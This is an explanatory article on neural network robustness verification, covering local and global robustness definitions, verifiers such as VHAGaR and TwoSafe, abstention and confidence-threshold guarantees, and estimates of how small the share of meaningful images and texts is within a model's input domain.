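# Are robustness guarantees over every possible input meaningful for image and language models?

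## What a robustness guarantee says and about which inputs

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a neural network behaves on a whole set of inputs, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that someone tried. A robustness guarantee is a proof, or a statistical bound, that small changes to an input leave the network's output stable. Most such proofs cover only inputs close to a few chosen ones. Some researchers try to prove stability at every input the network could accept, which means every possible array of pixels for an image model and every possible sequence of text fragments for a language model. Nearly all of these inputs look like television static or read as gibberish, so researchers disagree about whether a proof covering all of them is relevant to safety.

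### Models as functions, and how small changes break them

An image classifier is a function f from arrays of numbers to lists of scores. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) represents an image x as d₁ rows and d₂ columns of pixels, where each pixel has one channel (grey) or three (colour) and each channel has a value between 0 and 1. The classifier gives x a score for each of c classes, and its answer is the class with the highest score, written argmax f(x). A grey image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, is therefore a point in a space of 784 dimensions.

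A language model is also a function, but its inputs are sequences of tokens, which are chunks of one or more characters, each with an integer label. A separate program, the tokenizer, encodes text into tokens and decodes tokens back into text. Given a sequence, the model returns a score for every token in its vocabulary, and rescaling turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Software then picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities from each step gives a probability for any complete string, which is why *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings.

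An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter the model's output. In the usual image case described by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, people still see the original class but the model assigns the class the attacker wanted. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the altered inputs adversarial examples and compared them with random noise. For one small digit classifier, they searched for the smallest change to each training image that would alter the answer. Changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, almost twice as large, caused no errors, so a test using only that noise would have missed the weakness. Noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of images.

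Current systems still have this weakness. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* that subtle image changes led GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to describe something other than the original picture, with success rates of up to 97%.

### Local robustness and its limits

Since sampling can miss the inputs that matter, verification tries to rule them out by proof. Take a classifier f, one input x and a radius ε. The classifier is locally robust at x if

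for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x).

The symbol ‖x′ − x‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single channel value. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 brightness levels, so ε = 1/255 lets every value move up or down by one level. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also consider neighbourhoods defined by shifts, rotations and changes of brightness, where x′ can differ greatly from x at every pixel and still show the same thing.

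A verifier is a program that takes f, x and ε and tries to determine whether f is locally robust at x. In the set-up of *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), it has three possible outputs: a proof of local robustness, a counterexample (an x′ in the neighbourhood with a different answer), or "inconclusive". A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. The field's annual competition penalises unsoundness heavily. Under the 2025 rules, a correct result earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Their example of a single task consists of one digit classifier, one image, one ε and a time limit. The largest network in that year's contest had 138 million parameters. One set of tasks was devoted to vision transformers, image models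 that share their basic architecture with modern language models. Its two networks had only about 70,000 parameters each, because the proposers had made them shallow and narrow to make them easier to verify.

A proof of local robustness at x implies nothing about inputs outside the neighbourhood of x. Suppose a toy classifier takes one input between 0 and 1 and answers "A" below 0.5 and "B" from 0.5 upwards. With ε = 0.1, it can be proved locally robust at 0.2 and at 0.8, but at 0.45 a permitted change of 0.05 flips the answer.

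Proving robustness in more neighbourhoods is not a practical way to cover every input either. With ε = 0.1, each neighbourhood spans at most a fifth of the range in each dimension, so covering all 28-by-28 grey images would take at least 5⁷⁸⁴ neighbourhoods, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen add that even if a designer could list a finite set of relevant neighbourhoods, existing verifiers need a noticeable time for each one. Testing randomly drawn inputs can give a statistical bound on the share of failures among future inputs from the same source, but this requires an assumption about where future inputs come from, which does not follow from the local proofs.

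Global robustness requires a stability condition to hold at every input in the domain, though its exact definitions must exempt inputs close to the boundary between two classes. This requirement limits the size of the networks that can be verified. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) handles networks up to 500 units wide with up to 561 input values, while the earlier method it compares against reached 15 units.

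### Property, inputs, quantifier

A guarantee has three parts, and a researcher can change any of them while leaving the others alone: the property, the set of inputs for which the property is supposed to hold, and the quantifier, which fixes whether it must hold for all those inputs or for all but a small probability. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, borrow a standard form from program verification that keeps the parts visible:

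∀x, y. P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y).

P specifies which inputs the guarantee covers, Q is the required relation between an input x and the output y, and ∀ means "for all". For local robustness at a fixed input x₀, P(x) means "x is within ε of x₀" and Q(x, y) means "y is the model's answer at x₀".

Robustness is only one of the properties a guarantee can cover. Seshia and colleagues also discuss monotonicity, which would require a loan model not to approve one applicant and refuse another who earns more but is otherwise identical. Even for robustness, the changes a model should ignore depend on its job. In *Trustworthy AI* (2020), Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gives the example of a car with a dent in its side. A model that finds cars on the road should ignore the dent, but a model that checks quality at the end of a production line should not. Proving that dents don't affect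 the quality-control model's output would show that it can't do its job.

A whole-domain guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every input in the input domain, and a domain-relative guarantee is a proof that it holds for every input in a defined subset of that domain. Even a whole-domain guarantee depends on a decision about where the domain ends. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) defines global robustness over a box, for which a lower and an upper bound must be chosen for each input value.

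A distribution-relative guarantee replaces "for every input" with a bound on the probability of failure. The bound is Pr(Q fails at x) ≤ η, usually with a stated confidence, where Q is the property, x is drawn from a stated distribution 𝒟, and η is a small number. This probability is undefined unless the distribution is specified. A guarantee can also combine the two approaches. One formulation in Seshia and colleagues averages over inputs drawn from a distribution but takes the worst perturbation of each, which models an attacker who cannot choose the photograph but can choose how to tamper with it.

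A proof that a model is robust on all inputs near a hundred test images is hard to rank against a bound of one failure in ten thousand draws from a distribution, because neither guarantee implies the other.

### What Wing's question changes

Wing asks of any property to be verified, "what do we quantify over?" For an ordinary program, the answer is usually easy. A typical theorem covers all values of an integer variable or all sequences of steps that a system could execute. The published version of the essay, Wing (2021), cites early successes in checking device drivers and the protocols that keep processor caches consistent. On Wing's account, a learned model is intended to work only on data that real-world phenomena produce, so it is reasonable to quantify over some data distributions, but not all.

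Wing includes assumptions about the data in the notation. Traditionally, M ⊨ P means that a system M satisfies a property P (here P is the property itself, no longer the condition on inputs). For learned models, Wing proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D specifies those assumptions, including assumptions about data that nobody has seen yet.

Traditional verification has its own version of the extra term, E, M ⊨ P, in which E describes the environment. A proof about a device driver, for example, may assume a certain model of the operating system. Engineers were therefore restricting their theorems long before neural networks, but the restriction is now harder to write down. An operating system has documented interfaces, while nothing comparable describes the photographs that a car will take over the next ten years. Wing concedes that the assumptions in D may be the same ones that went into building the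 model, which makes the reasoning circular. To avoid this, Wing suggests either checking D separately with statistical tools or starting with a specification small enough for people to inspect and refining it from there.

Wing's answer also changes two parts of the guarantee. A distribution determines which inputs count and, because it weights them, makes it natural to tolerate rare failures. Someone who wants to exclude television static can do so without tolerating rare failures, by defining a subset of inputs and requiring a proof that covers every input in it.

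### Five sets of inputs

Much of the disagreement over guarantees on "all inputs" comes from sliding between sets that only partly overlap.

| Set | Which inputs belong to it | What settles membership |
|---|---|---|
| Input domain | Every input the model can formally accept | Array size and value range; vocabulary and maximum length |
| Reachable inputs | Those that someone or something can deliver to the deployed model through its real interface | Sensors, file formats, the tokenizer, access rights |
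| Meaningful inputs | Those that a competent person would recognise as an instance of the task | Human judgement |
| Operating domain | Those that fit the developer's written description of intended inputs and conditions | A document |
| Likely inputs | Those to which a stated distribution gives more than a negligible probability | The choice of distribution |

The input domain of a model that reads road signs includes an array in which every pixel has an independent random colour. This array is not meaningful, and whether it is reachable depends on the deployment. If the model runs behind a website that accepts image files, anyone can upload exactly this array. If it runs behind a camera in a car, some physical scene would have to produce the array through the lens and sensor, unless an attacker gets into the electronics behind the lens. Seshia and colleagues call this step from scene to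 pixels rendering.

An image of a snow-covered stop sign at night is meaningful and reachable, but it lies outside an operating domain that specifies daylight and clear weather. An adversarial version of a daylight photograph is also meaningful, and it is reachable on the website. Such an image is extremely unlikely under any distribution of ordinary photographs, but an attacker can submit one every time.

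The mathematical input domain includes images that an ordinary file cannot store. If pixel values can be any number from 0 to 1, the domain includes a grey image with every pixel at exactly 0.5, but the nearest values in a file with 256 brightness levels are 127/255 and 128/255. A verifier that works on the continuous range still covers this image.

Text gives a clearer example of a meaningful input that nobody can type. In the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, token 83 is "t" and token 258 is "he", so the sequence 83, 258 decodes to "the". But Vieira and colleagues show that the tokenizer always encodes the typed word "the" as the single token 1169. A readable prompt that begins with 83, 258 would look normal on a screen, but nobody could produce it by typing. The number of such alternative encodings grows exponentially with the length of the text, according to *Broken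 Tokens?* (2025), so the share of token sequences that can be typed shrinks quickly as the length limit rises.

There are also individual tokens that a tokenizer never produces. Many tokenizers start from single bytes or characters and merge neighbouring pieces in a fixed order, so a vocabulary can contain entries that the merging never produces. In *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) examined the common practice of extending a tokenizer to a new language by appending entries from a separately trained tokenizer. On average across 70 languages, between 3.6% and 10.5% of the added entries were unreachable through merges, depending on the tokenizer and the number of additions. These figures may overstate the problem for tokenizers such as Llama 3's, which can produce some tokens without merging.

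A token sequence that nobody can type can still reach the model. An interface that accepts token numbers directly lets a user send the pair 83, 258. The model can also generate the pair itself, because standard language models give every token sequence some probability, and software feeds the generated tokens back in as input.

The set of inputs a guarantee has to cover depends on the claim it is meant to support. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. British nuclear engineering formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and developers of the most capable AI systems have since written them into their safety frameworks (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

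## Definitions of robustness on every input

The simplest way to extend local robustness to the whole input domain is to require it at every input. Write class(f(x)) for the model's answer, argmax f(x). The naive definition of global robustness is then

∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

The definition requires that no small change to any input changes the answer. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) starts from this definition and then replaces it, because only a constant classifier, one that gives every input the same answer, can satisfy it.

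### Why only a constant classifier passes

To prove this, take any two images a and b, and a whole number N that is at least 1/ε. Define a series of blends,

xₖ = a + (k/N)(b − a), for k = 0, 1, …, N,

which starts at a and ends at b. Every value in a blend lies between the corresponding values in a and b, so each blend is itself in the input domain. Successive blends differ by at most 1/N, and so by at most ε, in any channel value. The naive definition therefore forces x₀ and x₁ into the same class, then x₁ and x₂, and so on up to b. Since a and b could be any two images, all images share one class.

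With ε = 0.1, ten steps of blending turn a handwritten 3 into a handwritten 7. A classifier that labels both correctly must change its answer at some step, and the blends on either side of that step are a counterexample to robustness on every input. The argument doesn't depend on any facts about neural networks, so it holds however the classifier is trained. A person who had to call every blend either a 3 or a 7 would fail in the same way.

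The proof also works for real image files, which have 256 brightness levels. If ε is one level, we can start from a and repeatedly move every channel that differs from b one level towards it. This turns a into b in at most 255 steps, and an ordinary file can store every image along the way. If the permitted change is one level in a single pixel, getting from one 28-by-28 grey image to another can take up to 784 × 255 = 199,920 steps, but the conclusion is the same. The steps are impossible only if ε is less than one level, in which case no change is permitted and every classifier satisfies the definition.

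For text, suppose the inputs are all sequences of n tokens and the permitted change is replacing one token. Any sequence can then be turned into any other in at most n steps by replacing its tokens one at a time. So if a filter labels each prompt "allow" or "block", and no one-token replacement ever changes the label, every prompt of length n gets the same label. The label could still depend on length, but if insertions and deletions were also permitted, prompts of every length would have to get the same label.

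Excluding meaningless inputs would not fix the naive definition for text, though it might seem to for images, where the walk from a 3 to a 7 passes through blends that show no digit. If each word is one token, changing one token at a time turns "how to bake a cake" into "how to make a cake" and then "how to make a bomb". All three are readable, and a filter should change its answer at the last step.

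In each version, a model must give two inputs the same answer if a chain of permitted changes connects them. Athavale and colleagues explain that some earlier fairness verifiers relied on this by comparing only inputs with the same categorical features, which cuts the input domain into disconnected pieces. The answer can then differ between pieces but must be constant within each one. This does not help with images, because pixels are not categorical.

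A small classifier makes the repaired definitions easier to compare. It takes one number x between 0 and 1, and gives class A the score 10(1 − x) and class B the score 10x. It answers A when x is below 0.5 and B otherwise. It fails the naive definition with ε = 0.1 because it answers A at 0.45 and B at 0.55.

### Bounding the change in output

One repair keeps every input and relaxes the requirement on the output. Write fᵢ(x) for the score of class i, D for a region of inputs, which can be the whole input domain, and β for the largest permitted change in a score:

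∀x, x′ ∈ D: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)| ≤ β for every class i.

This is the epsilon-delta form, named after the letters researchers usually use for the two limits. It appeared in *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an influential verifier of the same name. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that this form allows boundaries between classes because nearby inputs must have similar scores but can have different labels. In the example, moving x by 0.1 changes each score by 1, so the classifier passes with β = 1 even though its label changes between x = 0.45 and x = 0.55.

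Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that this form does not capture what users want from a classifier, which is an unchanged class. It does guarantee an unchanged class when the top score leads every other score by more than 2β, because a permitted change lowers the top score by at most β and raises any other score by at most β. In the example, this guarantee covers every input more than 0.1 from the boundary, which is the best possible result. For a real network the guarantee can be much weaker, since a single steep region anywhere in the domain raises β for all inputs.

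The form is more natural when the output is a quantity. Wang, Huang and Zhu, in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, apply it to a simulated car that follows another and uses a network to estimate the distance from camera images. Their analysis of the controller shows that the car stays safe if the estimate is off by at most 0.14. The network's worst error on the dataset was 0.0730, and they proved that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 can move the estimate by at most 0.0568. The total, 0.1298, is within the limit. The bound of 0.0568 holds for every possible image, but 0.0730 is only the maximum over a dataset, so an unfamiliar image could produce a larger error.

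To check the property, a verifier feeds x to one copy of the network and x′ to a second copy, and searches for a pair that breaks the bound. These networks consist mainly of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In the worst case, the verifier has to consider both states of every neuron, or 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons. In a small neighbourhood of one input, many neurons stay in one state and the verifier can ignore the other. This happens much less often over a large domain, and the second copy doubles the number of neurons. Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons, but global robustness for only a few dozen.

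Later methods are faster because they track the difference between the copies at every neuron. Wang and colleagues give the example of a tiny network whose output can change by at most 0.2. One approximation gave a limit of 1.5 when they bounded the copies separately, but 0.3 when they tracked the differences. They obtained bounds for digit classifiers with up to 5,824 hidden neurons in less than five hours. These upper limits can be loose. For one output of the largest network, the proved limit was 1.521, while the largest change an attack produced was 0.519. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* still uses the epsilon-delta form. It tightens such bounds by splitting the problem according to whether the difference at a chosen neuron is positive or negative. Its 817 test problems include networks that recognize traffic signs.

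### Adding an answer that means "abstain"

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, instead give the classifier an extra answer, ⊥, with which it declines to choose a class. Write F(x) for the answer, including ⊥. The definition is

∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ F(x) = F(x′) or F(x) = ⊥ or F(x′) = ⊥.

This definition exempts inputs on which the model abstains (outputs ⊥). The walk from a 3 to a 7 no longer yields a contradiction, because the model must abstain at least once along the way.

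The construction relies on a limit Kᵢ on how fast each score can change per unit of distance, anywhere in the input space. Suppose class j has the top score yⱼ at x. Within a radius r, yⱼ can fall by at most Kⱼr and another score yᵢ can rise by at most Kᵢr. The model therefore computes a score for abstaining,

y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)r over all classes i other than j,

and names class j only if yⱼ is higher than y⊥. Whenever it names a class, the original classifier is locally robust at x with radius r.

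Setting r = ε/2 is enough to satisfy the global definition. Suppose two inputs at most ε apart got different classes and neither got ⊥. Their midpoint lies within ε/2 of both, so the original classifier would have to give it both classes, which is impossible. In the example, both limits are 10 and r is 0.05, so the model abstains whenever the top score leads by at most 1, which happens for inputs from 0.45 to 0.55.

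A model that always abstains also satisfies the definition, so the guarantee is useful only together with a measure of how often the model answers. Leino and colleagues discourage abstention by training the network as if ⊥ were never the correct label. They report the share of test images that a model both classifies correctly and certifies as robust, which was 63% for handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58 in straight-line distance. That radius corresponds to a typical change of about 0.056 per pixel. They also trained a large model on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, within hours. The method scales because it multiplies together one limit per layer and needs no search over pairs of inputs. A whole-domain guarantee is therefore possible for fairly large networks if their designers train them for it and accept some abstentions.

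The mathematics behind a certification method does not guarantee that the software implementing it is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that the software of Leino and colleagues was unsound. It certified outputs in which all scores were equal, although a model should abstain on ties. They also repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which leaves the classifier's behaviour essentially unchanged. The software then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. They wrote a replacement that uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, and proved its code correct.

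### Confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold leaves the classifier as it is and exempts inputs on which its own score is low. Athavale and colleagues measure confidence by softmax, the standard rescaling of scores into probabilities. They define conf(f(x)) as the largest of these probabilities. Their 2024 definition is

∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > τ ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

The threshold τ applies to only one input of the pair. With τ = 0.8, the property fails in the example because the classifier outputs A at 0.43 with confidence 0.802 but outputs B at 0.53. With τ = 0.9, the property holds because every input with confidence above the threshold is more than 0.1 from the boundary.

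Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence by the lead of the top score over the runner-up, without converting scores into probabilities. For a class c, a kind of perturbation and a lead δ, they require that if f assigns an input to c with a lead of at least δ, no perturbation of that kind changes the answer. They then look for the smallest δ that meets this requirement, which they call the minimal globally robust bound. In the example the bound is 2, since any input with a larger lead is more than 0.1 from the boundary. The bound is more informative than a yes or no at one threshold, because it shows how much of the domain the guarantee must exclude.

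TwoSafe, the 2026 verifier by Athavale and colleagues, can also check a symmetric version, which requires agreement only when both answers are confident:

∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > τ and conf(f(x′)) > τ ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

With τ = 0.8, the example passes because the confident A inputs end at about 0.43 and the confident B inputs begin at about 0.57, more than 0.1 apart. The paper justifies the weaker requirement with a picture of a dog that the network labels "dog" with 95% confidence. If a small change to the picture makes the network label it "cat" with 60% confidence, a system that rejects all answers below 80% would not act on the mistake.

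The justification holds only if the deployed system rejects those answers. If it does, the symmetric definition is the same as the abstain definition, with ⊥ standing for every answer at or below the threshold. If the software acts on unconfident answers, the proof does not protect the dog. Even when the system enforces the threshold, the symmetric version permits a change that the one-sided version rules out. In the example, an input at 0.53 gets an unconfident B and would go to a person for review, but an attacker can get a confident A by moving it to 0.43.

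Both softmax definitions depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the example's scores by one tenth leaves its answers unchanged but lowers its highest confidence on any input from nearly 1 to 0.73. At τ = 0.8 it then satisfies both definitions, because its confidence is always below the threshold and every input is exempt. The TwoSafe paper warns of such vacuous guarantees. A proof at a given threshold should therefore come with evidence that confidence exceeds the threshold on some inputs.

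### What verifiers have proved

VHAGaR, the verifier by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, computes upper and lower bounds on the minimal globally robust bound. The upper bound is a lead at or above which it has proved the network robust, and the lower bound comes from a counterexample. They compared VHAGaR with Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, on six image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons. With a three-hour time limit, the average gap between the two bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. These figures appear to be in units of raw score. The largest lead that any input could reach ranged from 3.3 in one network to 147 in another, so a gap of 1.9 can be trivial or very large depending on the network. In the paper's main comparison, all of Marabou's upper bounds were above the largest lead that any input could reach, so they guaranteed nothing. VHAGaR's upper bounds averaged 37% of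 that lead.

In one experiment, the attacker could black out a 3-by-3 square at the centre of the image and wanted to turn a 2 into a 3. VHAGaR computed the exact bound. Sampling from a dataset or at random gave lower bounds about a third as high, so testing alone would have made the network look robust at leads where counterexamples exist. Across all experiments, VHAGaR's lower bounds were on average 9.2 times those from checking 70,000 dataset images.

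The one-sided softmax definition was at first practical only for very small networks. The 2024 paper describes networks with up to 50 neurons, although the TwoSafe paper puts its limit at 15. On a network that rates credit risk, Athavale and colleagues found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. They also applied the definition to fairness, testing whether changing only a defendant's recorded ethnicity could alter a prediction of reoffending. They found a counterexample at a threshold of 0.99 and the proof succeeded only at 0.999, so the guarantee covers only people for whom the network's confidence is nearly 100%.

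TwoSafe can handle larger networks because it tracks pairs of inputs through the network together and bounds how far apart they become. It also avoids the earlier method's coarse approximation of softmax, which could be off by as much as 0.40 for a network with five classes. The table gives the lowest thresholds at which Athavale and colleagues obtained a proof within two hours.

| Network's task | Input values | ReLU neurons | ε | One-sided | Symmetric |
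|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Classify particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Recognise activity from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Recognise activity from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The sensor values run from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.01 is 0.5% of their range. At that ε, a threshold of 0.6 was too low even for the symmetric property, and TwoSafe found a counterexample. Proof time depends on more than network size. The activity network has the most neurons, but its proofs took seconds, partly because its developers had trained it in a way that makes verification easier. The one-sided proof for the aircraft network took almost two hours at a threshold of 0.7 and three minutes at 0.99, which exempts more inputs.

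The aircraft result is also weaker than the term "global" suggests. It is a domain-relative guarantee, because the verified region confines three of the five inputs to narrow intervals. The authors found inputs that exceeded the threshold for the other three networks but not for this one, so they could not rule out that the guarantee is vacuous.

### Does confidence separate sense from noise?

Confidence thresholds exempt inputs near a boundary between classes. They exempt noise only when the network's confidence on it falls below the threshold. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for images that people could not recognise but that a classifier labelled with high confidence. They found images with confidence as high as 99.99%, some of which looked like static.

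Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) showed that ReLU networks are almost always highly confident far from their training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. An input multiplied by a growing factor eventually stays inside one region. There, the gaps between the class scores grow in proportion to the factor, and the confidence approaches 1 unless the leading scores grow at the same rate. Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so this scaling soon leaves the input domain of an image model. For images, the theorem shows only that the architecture does not itself make confidence fall as inputs become less like the training data.

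VHAGaR's results give more direct evidence about bounded images. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen computed the largest lead that any possible image could reach. The largest lead among images in the dataset was only 29% to 73% of that maximum, depending on the network. The inputs on which these networks are most confident are therefore not in the dataset. Some of them might be idealised digits rather than noise, but a high threshold doesn't select for real images.

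This affects which inputs the guarantee protects. For one digit classifier, real images reached at most 30% of the largest possible lead. For shifts of one to three pixels in each direction, the minimal globally robust bound was 93%, so the guarantee covered none of the real digits. Blacking out a 5-by-5 square in a corner gave a bound of 9%, low enough to cover many of them. Across all experiments, VHAGaR's upper bound averaged 90% of the largest lead among real images, or 69% when shifts and rotations were excluded.

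Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen find the high bounds for small shifts counterintuitive, since people barely notice such changes. A likely reason is that the definition includes inputs that look nothing like digits. Shifting an image of one-pixel stripes by one pixel turns it into its negative, whereas shifting a digit changes it much less because most neighbouring pixels are alike. If the network classifies even one such striped pattern with high confidence, then classifies it differently after the shift, the bound rises for every digit in the same class. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen regard their property as an over-approximation of the meaningful inputs, and these results suggest that the extra inputs can raise the bound considerably.

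An abstain class does not solve this by itself. Leino and colleagues hope that a model will abstain only on inputs unlike the data, but their training penalises abstention on real images without rewarding it on noise. The model still assigns a class to a meaningless image if one class scores far enough above the rest. None of the definitions requires that class to be correct, so a network could label all static "lion" with complete confidence and be perfectly robust on static.

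Later work changes the network so that its confidence must fall. In *Towards Neural Networks that Provably Know When They Don't Know* (2020), Meinke and Hein add two density models, one for the training data and a broader one for everything else. The combined classifier weights the network's answer by the first density and a uniform guess over the classes by the second. Far from the training data the second density dominates, so with ten classes the confidence provably approaches 10%. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained networks and proved that their confidence stays low throughout a small neighbourhood around each of many images unrelated to the task.

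With such a classifier, a confidence threshold would exempt much of the noise. But these proofs cover only inputs that are far from the data by a chosen measure or close to particular unrelated images, and neither set contains every meaningless input. TwoSafe also could not check the combined classifier as it stands, because it accepts only piecewise linear networks and the density models are not piecewise linear.

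## How much of the input domain is meaningful

Almost every input that a whole-domain guarantee covers is noise. We can estimate how small the meaningful fraction is by comparing the number of bits needed to store an arbitrary input with the average number needed to store a real photograph or text after good compression.

### Counting photographs and texts

Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times, with a 90% chance of heads on each toss. There are 2^1,000 possible sequences, but nearly every run contains about 100 tails, and only about 2^469 sequences do. The exponent 469 is the entropy of the run, which is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the sequence that came up. Sequences with a probability near 2^−469 form the typical set. Almost every run produces a sequence in this set, even though the set contains only about one in 2^531 of all possible sequences.

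Nobody knows p for photographs, but a density model, a network that assigns a probability to every possible image, can estimate it. Researchers average the model's estimate of −log₂ p over photographs it wasn't trained on, then divide by the number of values in an image to get b, measured in bits per dimension.

Classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually take 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, or 150,528 values. At 8 bits per value, an arbitrary image takes 1,204,224 bits. If photographs take only b bits per value, their share of the domain is about

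2^(−(8 − b) × 150,528).

*Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) reports b = 2.64 for ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels. With that value, the share is 2^−806,830, or about 10^−242,880.

The value of b comes from images of lower resolution than the 224 × 224 images in the estimate. Li and colleagues found 3.32 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.95 at 64 × 64, so b falls as resolution rises, probably because neighbouring pixels become more alike. At 224 × 224 it is likely to be below 2.64, which would make the share even smaller. Errors in the density model also tend to raise b, since no model can on average compress photographs below their true entropy. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, warn that details such as how the images are shrunk can shift b by 0.5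 or more. A shift of 0.5 changes the share by a factor of 10^22,657, but no plausible correction makes photographs common. For grey images of 64 × 64 pixels, Guth and colleagues estimate that about 10^5,180 of the 10^9,860 possible images are natural.

For text, the counterpart of b is the cross-entropy h, the average of −log₂ p over the tokens of real text, where p is the probability a language model gives each token based on the preceding ones. Predicting text and compressing it are equivalent tasks (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026), so h is also the number of bits per token that a compressor built on the model would need.

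GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so an arbitrary token takes 15.6 bits. OpenAI measures its models' cross-entropy on a fixed set of its own code, and one model reached about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If this figure uses natural logarithms and is per token, which is the usual convention, h is about 1.1 bits. The share of 1,000-token sequences that look like such code is then about

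2^(−(15.6 − 1.1) × 1,000) = 2^−14,500,

or 10^−4,365. The calculation is rough, because OpenAI's newer models have larger vocabularies than GPT-2, but a larger vocabulary makes the share smaller. The tokenizer described in OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the documentation for a family of open-weight models, has 201,088 tokens, or 17.6 bits per arbitrary token.

As models improve, h falls even though the text stays the same, so earlier models overestimated the number of text-like sequences. On OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 reached only about 0.99, and the drop from there to 0.76 shrinks the estimated set of 1,000-token programs by a factor of about 10^100. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this cross-entropy has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

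### Typical inputs and meaningful inputs

The typical set is only a proxy for the meaningful inputs. In the coin example, the most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads, which is not typical. Images of one flat colour can also be highly probable without being typical. Two older density models, trained on small photographs, gave every flat image a higher probability than every real one. Li and colleagues separated the two groups perfectly by measuring how far each image's −log₂ p was from the average in either direction.

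Photographs also lack the coin's uniformity. Guth and colleagues found that the probabilities of individual ImageNet photographs differ by factors of up to about 10^14,000. Small objects on blank backgrounds are the most probable, and dense textures are the least. The 10^5,180 images in their count are therefore not roughly equally likely. Even without uniformity, at most 2^H images can have a probability of 2^−H or higher, because probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. If H is the entropy, the estimate covers every image at least as probable as the average photograph, but it may leave out busier ones.

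Most of the bits in b describe fine detail, which people could do without. *CoD* (2025) describes a compressor that reduces a 512 × 512 image to 64 bits while preserving what it depicts. But a photograph with slight random grain is still recognisable, even though a density model would assign it a very low probability. Meaningful images must therefore far outnumber typical ones.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the common limit ε = 8/255, a change that people often cannot see. Within this limit, each value can take 17 levels, or 4.09 bits. A single photograph with no values near black or white therefore has 17^150,528, or about 2^615,278, nearly indistinguishable versions, far more than the 2^397,394 images that the density model's estimate allows for all photographs together.

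Even so, the share stays tiny if we count every image within eight levels of any image at least as probable as the average photograph. There are at most 2^(397,394 + 615,278) such images, or 10^−57,663 of the domain. This upper limit counts images in overlapping neighbourhoods more than once, and for changes of more than 20 levels it exceeds the size of the whole domain, so it no longer limits the share. People can recognise many pictures through noise heavier than 20 levels, so the true share of recognisable images is larger by an unknown amount.

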